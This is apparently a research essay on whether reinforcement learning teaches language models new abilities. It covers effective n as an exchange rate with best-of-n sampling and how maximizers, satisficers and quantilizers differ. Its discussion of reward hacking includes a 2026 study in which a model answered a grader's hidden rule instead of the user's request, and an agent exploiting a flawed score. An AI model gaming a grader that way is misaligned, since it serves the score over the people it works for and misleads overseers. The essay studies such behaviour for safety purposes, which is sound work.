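Liu proves that the base model must overtake the trained model if the hardest prompts depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If a strategy that training favors also works on the hardest prompts, the trained model may stay ahead even if it does worse on some prompts. And if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, training can improve accuracy without doing worse on any prompt.

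Liu checks the theory against published results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The trained model led the base model by 14.9 points with one try, 10.4 with 16 and 3.0 with 64. With 256 tries, the base model led by 0.8 points. This fits the theory, but a 0.8-point difference on one dataset is weak evidence.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because the model assumes that training never improves a strategy or creates a new one. Researchers disagree about whether that is true of real training.

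### Does training reach new answers?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only reweights answers the base model could already give, or whether enough training, or training of the right kind, teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. ProRL argues for the second view, based on tasks where the base model failed even with many samples.

The hypothesis that training only reweights the base model's answers can be tested. Wu and colleagues show that if training does nothing except favor correct answers on each prompt, with a penalty on KL divergence, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by some factor r. The success rate then can't fall on any prompt, for any number of tries. Under the formula for n, the exchange rate on each prompt is at most r. It is close to r when the base model rarely succeeds and lower when it often does. With r = 6, for instance,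 n is 5.9 for a base success rate of 1% and 2.8 for a rate of 50%.

Wu and colleagues found that some questions were lost after training, which contradicts the prediction that no prompt gets worse. Bhatnagar found that training raised the odds of a correct image by a factor of six on average, but the factor differed greatly between prompts, and sampling noise couldn't explain most of the variation. Multiplying the odds by the same factor for every prompt would have given an accuracy of 61.5%, below the actual 68.0%.

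These results rule out the simplest version of reweighting, but they don't show that training creates new abilities. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to favor what works on one prompt can improve or worsen its answers to another. Liu's model includes this effect without adding new strategies.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. When they applied it directly after pretraining on raw text, success on grade-school math problems rose with both 1 and 32 tries. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised success with 1 try but lowered it with 32. They conclude that the fine-tuning,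 not the reinforcement learning, limits exploration.

That could explain some of the disagreement, since the base model for ProRL had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. But 32 tries is not many, and on some Reasoning Gym tasks ProRL was still ahead at 32 and fell behind only after 100 or more.

An exchange rate with no upper limit does not prove that no amount of sampling could replace the training, because it can have several other causes. If the method for picking among samples is poor, the base model's accuracy can stay below the trained model's however many samples are drawn, even when many of them are correct. A trained model that is always right has no finite exchange rate on a prompt that the base model answers correctly 99% of the time. Sampling settings can also make an answer impossible. Wu and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens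 at each step, so any answer that needs one of those tokens has a probability of exactly zero.

Without such a setting, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the exchange rate with a perfect picker is finite unless the trained model is always right. It may still be too large to measure. If all 8,192 base-model samples fail on a prompt that the trained model solves half the time, we can conclude only that the rate for that prompt is probably above about 1,900.

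Training can produce a very large exchange rate without teaching a new skill, by making the model more reliable at steps the base model already often gets right. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole puzzle about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves 36% of such puzzles, and one try is worth about 465,000 base tries. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain ProRL's gains on graph coloring, arc_1d and boxnet, but they haven't tested it.

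## What an effective n says about maximizing and satisficing

A policy that looks for the best answer can have the same effective n as one that stops at the first acceptable answer. A *maximizer* chooses the highest-scoring option it can find, while a *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. The idea of satisficing goes back to "A behavioral model of rational choice", a 1955 article by the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) builds on it to model choice when a target is still out of reach.

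A *quantilizer* chooses at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a way to limit how hard an AI system optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, calls it a formalization of satisficing. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) explains that a quantilizer imitates the reference distribution when q = 1 and always picks the top-scoring option as q approaches zero.

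Quantilizers are appealing because they protect against a flawed scorer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the options to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. If the heap has 10,000 apples and the scorer mistakenly ranks the rotten one first, a maximizer always picks it, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 tries on average. A q-quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution does.

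In practice this protection has helped, but not consistently. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score given to the agent differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize those points leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent on the real aim in all three games. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

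### The ranks each kind of policy produces

Barring ties, a maximizer that can find any possible answer always has a rank of 1.

A satisficer's ranks depend on how it chooses among acceptable answers, which the definition doesn't specify. It could always give the same acceptable answer, or even pick the best one. The usual model is a *threshold policy*, which accepts the first base sample to reach a fixed score. This is the same as the rewind-and-repeat procedure of Beirami and colleagues. If a share w of base answers reach the score, each of those becomes 1/w times as likely and the rest never appear. The policy's ranks are then uniform between 1 − w and 1.

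A quantilizer with q = w changes the base model's probabilities in exactly the same way as a threshold policy, so ranks on any one prompt can't distinguish the two. Their ranks can differ when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose half the base answers to an easy prompt reach the required score, but only 1% of the answers to a hard one do. The threshold policy's ranks start at 0.5 on the easy prompt and at 0.99 on the hard one, while a 0.1-quantilizer's ranks start at 0.9 on both.

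Best-of-n has no such floor. Its ranks have the density n·u^(n−1), so mediocre answers become rare but never impossible.

### Why one average cannot separate them

A threshold policy that accepts the top 10% of base answers has an average rank of 0.95, the same as best-of-19, so its effective n is 19. Many other policies have the same average.

| Policy | n from the mean | n from the median | Share of answers ranked below 0.9 |
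|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 19 | 13.5% |
| Soft selection by rank | 19 | 19.7 | 13.5% |
| Threshold policy or quantilizer, top 10% | 19 | 13.5 | 0% |
| Always an answer of rank 0.95 | 19 | 13.5 | 0% |
| Top answer 90% of the time, otherwise a base sample | 19 | infinite | 9% |

The second row is the policy with the least possible KL divergence for this average rank. Soft best-of-n approaches it as n grows, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks like 1/n.

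A quick first test is to compute n from both the mean and the median. The two values agree for best-of-n. For a threshold policy with a high bar, the n from the median is about 0.69 times the n from the mean. If the n from the median is far higher than the n from the mean, this suggests a policy that usually does very well but sometimes fails. The maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't help here, since it gives 19.3 for the threshold policy.

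The fourth row shows why two numbers aren't enough. Any policy whose ranks are symmetric around 0.95 gives effective n values of 19 and 13.5, whether the ranks fill the range from 0.9 to 1 or all equal 0.95. So we should compare the full distribution of ranks with u^n.

If we suspect a cutoff at rank 0.9 before looking at the data, we can test for it with few policy answers, because best-of-19 would place 21 independent answers in a row above 0.9 less than 5% of the time. But the ranks have to be precise. With 100 base answers per prompt, a policy answer whose true rank is 0.91 appears to fall below 0.9 about 29% of the time, which makes a sharp cutoff look gradual. With 1,000 base answers, this still happens about one time in eight.

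Pooling prompts can also hide a threshold completely. In best-of-n, once we know the runner-up's rank, the winner's rank is equally likely to be anywhere above it. Best-of-n therefore has the same distribution of ranks as a threshold policy whose threshold is set at random, at the rank of the second-best of n draws. If a satisficer's fixed score is easy to reach on some prompts and hard on others in just the right proportions, its pooled ranks will follow u^n exactly. Real prompts are unlikely to match those proportions, but they could come close enough to make a satisficer look like best-of-n. It is safer to draw many policy answers to each of a few prompts and look at each prompt separately.

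### What a threshold costs

Beirami and colleagues prove that, without ties, a threshold policy has

KL = log(1/w) and win rate = 1 − w/2.

At w = 0.1 the threshold policy's divergence is 2.30 nats, compared with 2.00 for best-of-19, which has the same win rate. When n is large, the threshold policy needs about 0.31 nats more than best-of-n for the same win rate. It excludes every answer below the threshold, which increases divergence, but it doesn't favor excellent answers over barely acceptable ones.

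In one of their examples, a model has three outputs with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. A threshold that rejects only the worst output gives a win rate of 0.65 at 0.36 nats. Best-of-n, extended to fractional n, reaches the same win rate at about 0.21 nats. In another example, where every output is improbable, they again find that the threshold policy has a worse trade-off.

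The comparison reverses if we count samples. The threshold policy uses 10 tries on average to match best-of-19, and Beirami and colleagues conclude that it raises reward more effectively for a given amount of compute. The comparison also reverses if we measure the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases, which a quantilizer limits. That factor is 10 for the threshold policy and nearly 19 for best-of-19. I would not call either policy more restrained without saying which measure I meant.

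### Does a modest n show bounded optimization?

The argument that it does starts from a plausible idea about reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in ways the designers didn't want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the intuition that such tricks take more optimization pressure to find than the desired behavior. A policy with an n of 19 does only about as well as picking the best of 19 ordinary answers. It seems to follow that the policy optimizes weakly and has probably not found any tricks. (The paper itself doesn't expect deliberate limits on optimization to be worth their cost, because they would reduce performance across the board.)

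The last row of the table is a counterexample. That policy's n is 19, yet it gives the single highest-scoring answer nine times in ten, even if the base model would produce that answer once in a billion samples. If that answer is a trick, a quantilizer with the same n would produce it at most ten times as often as the base model, because a quantilizer limits how much more likely any answer can become. An average rank implies no such limit.

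The guarantee also weakens when a policy makes many choices in a row. Choosing from the top half at each step gives an n of only 3, but over 20 steps it can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as under the base model. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

It is even harder to infer from n whether a policy aims to maximize or satisfice. Best-of-n always picks the best answer it has found, so it is itself a maximizer with a limited search. We should expect a modest n from a maximizer that can't search far.

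Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how limits in ability can complicate such inferences. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on a grid. It made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew and the walls became denser, though the task stayed the same. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. In another test, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A poor route can therefore result from distraction as well as from low ability or satisficing.

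A maximizer can even have a satisficer's ranks. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each sample as a box that costs c to open and contains a random reward v. The aim is to maximize the best reward found minus the total cost. When the distribution of rewards is known, the optimal strategy is to keep sampling until a reward reaches the level τ at which

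the average of max(0, v − τ) = c.

At that level, one more sample would on average gain exactly what it costs. This is a threshold policy, derived entirely from maximizing.

If the reward is an answer's rank, the left side equals (1 − τ)²/2. A penalty of 0.005 per sample then gives a bar τ of 0.9 and an n of 19. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller raises the bar to 0.99 and n to 199. In practice the reward distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate τ while sampling and stop once the best reward exceeds a cautious upper estimate of τ. On two datasets of prompts, this method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples on average.

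A large n isn't good evidence of maximizing either. A satisficer that accepts only the top thousandth of base answers has an n of 1,999, and one that accepts only the best possible answer behaves just like a maximizer. MIRI's summary raises a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing can be a very effective way to reach a threshold.

Earlier tuning can also make n small. Suppose that, under the same scorer, the base model behaves like best-of-10 of some earlier checkpoint and the policy like best-of-100 of that checkpoint. The policy's n relative to the base model is then 10, because it measures only the selection added by the latest round of training.

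### Checking whether n moves

These explanations predict different changes in n when we change the measurement. Varying the effort allowed is probably the most informative change. The table compares best-of-n with two satisficers. Both stop at the first acceptable answer, or give the best one they found if they run out of tries.

| Tries allowed | n of the maximizer | n of a satisficer, top 10% | n of a satisficer, top 1% |
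|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 199 |

With 16 tries, the stricter satisficer rarely reaches its bar, so it behaves almost identically to the maximizer. The difference becomes obvious only when extra tries stop helping. A maximizer that weighs the effort of sampling also levels off, but its n rises again if each sample takes less effort, while the n of a satisficer with a fixed bar doesn't change.

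For a trained model, more effort could mean more time to reason or more chances to revise. If n doesn't rise with more effort, the model may be satisficing or may be unable to improve its answer. To tell which, we need a separate estimate of what the model could do.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build such an estimate into their measure:

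goal-directedness = (actual − random)/(achievable − random).

Each term is an average performance, and "achievable" means what the model would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and a model could average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if its towers are short. An effective n doesn't adjust for ability, so an n of 4 could be the best a model can do or far below it.

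Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately to find the achievable level. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that they could repeat. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed. If encouragement doesn't raise n, that is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

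Changing the scorer tests whether the policy is pursuing something other than what the first scorer measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model still in training was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. A scorer based on the user's request would rank that answer at the bottom, while one based on the grader's rule would rank it at the top.

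*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that maximizes one objective while keeping the others above acceptable levels. Such a system could have a large n on its main objective and a modest n on the rest, so we can call it a maximizer or a satisficer only with respect to a particular score. A modest n under every scorer we try is more informative than a modest n under one, though we can't try every possible goal.

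Ranking the policy against earlier checkpoints shows how much of the selection happened before the latest training. In the example above, n would rise from 10 to 100. Ranking it against a model trained only on raw text would capture still more of that selection, but the policy may then beat nearly every base sample, which would make n very hard to measure.

A model that clearly could do better may still not be a satisficer. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. A model that stops early for that reason is trading accuracy against length, as the maximizer in Kalayci and colleagues' analysis trades reward against the cost of another sample.
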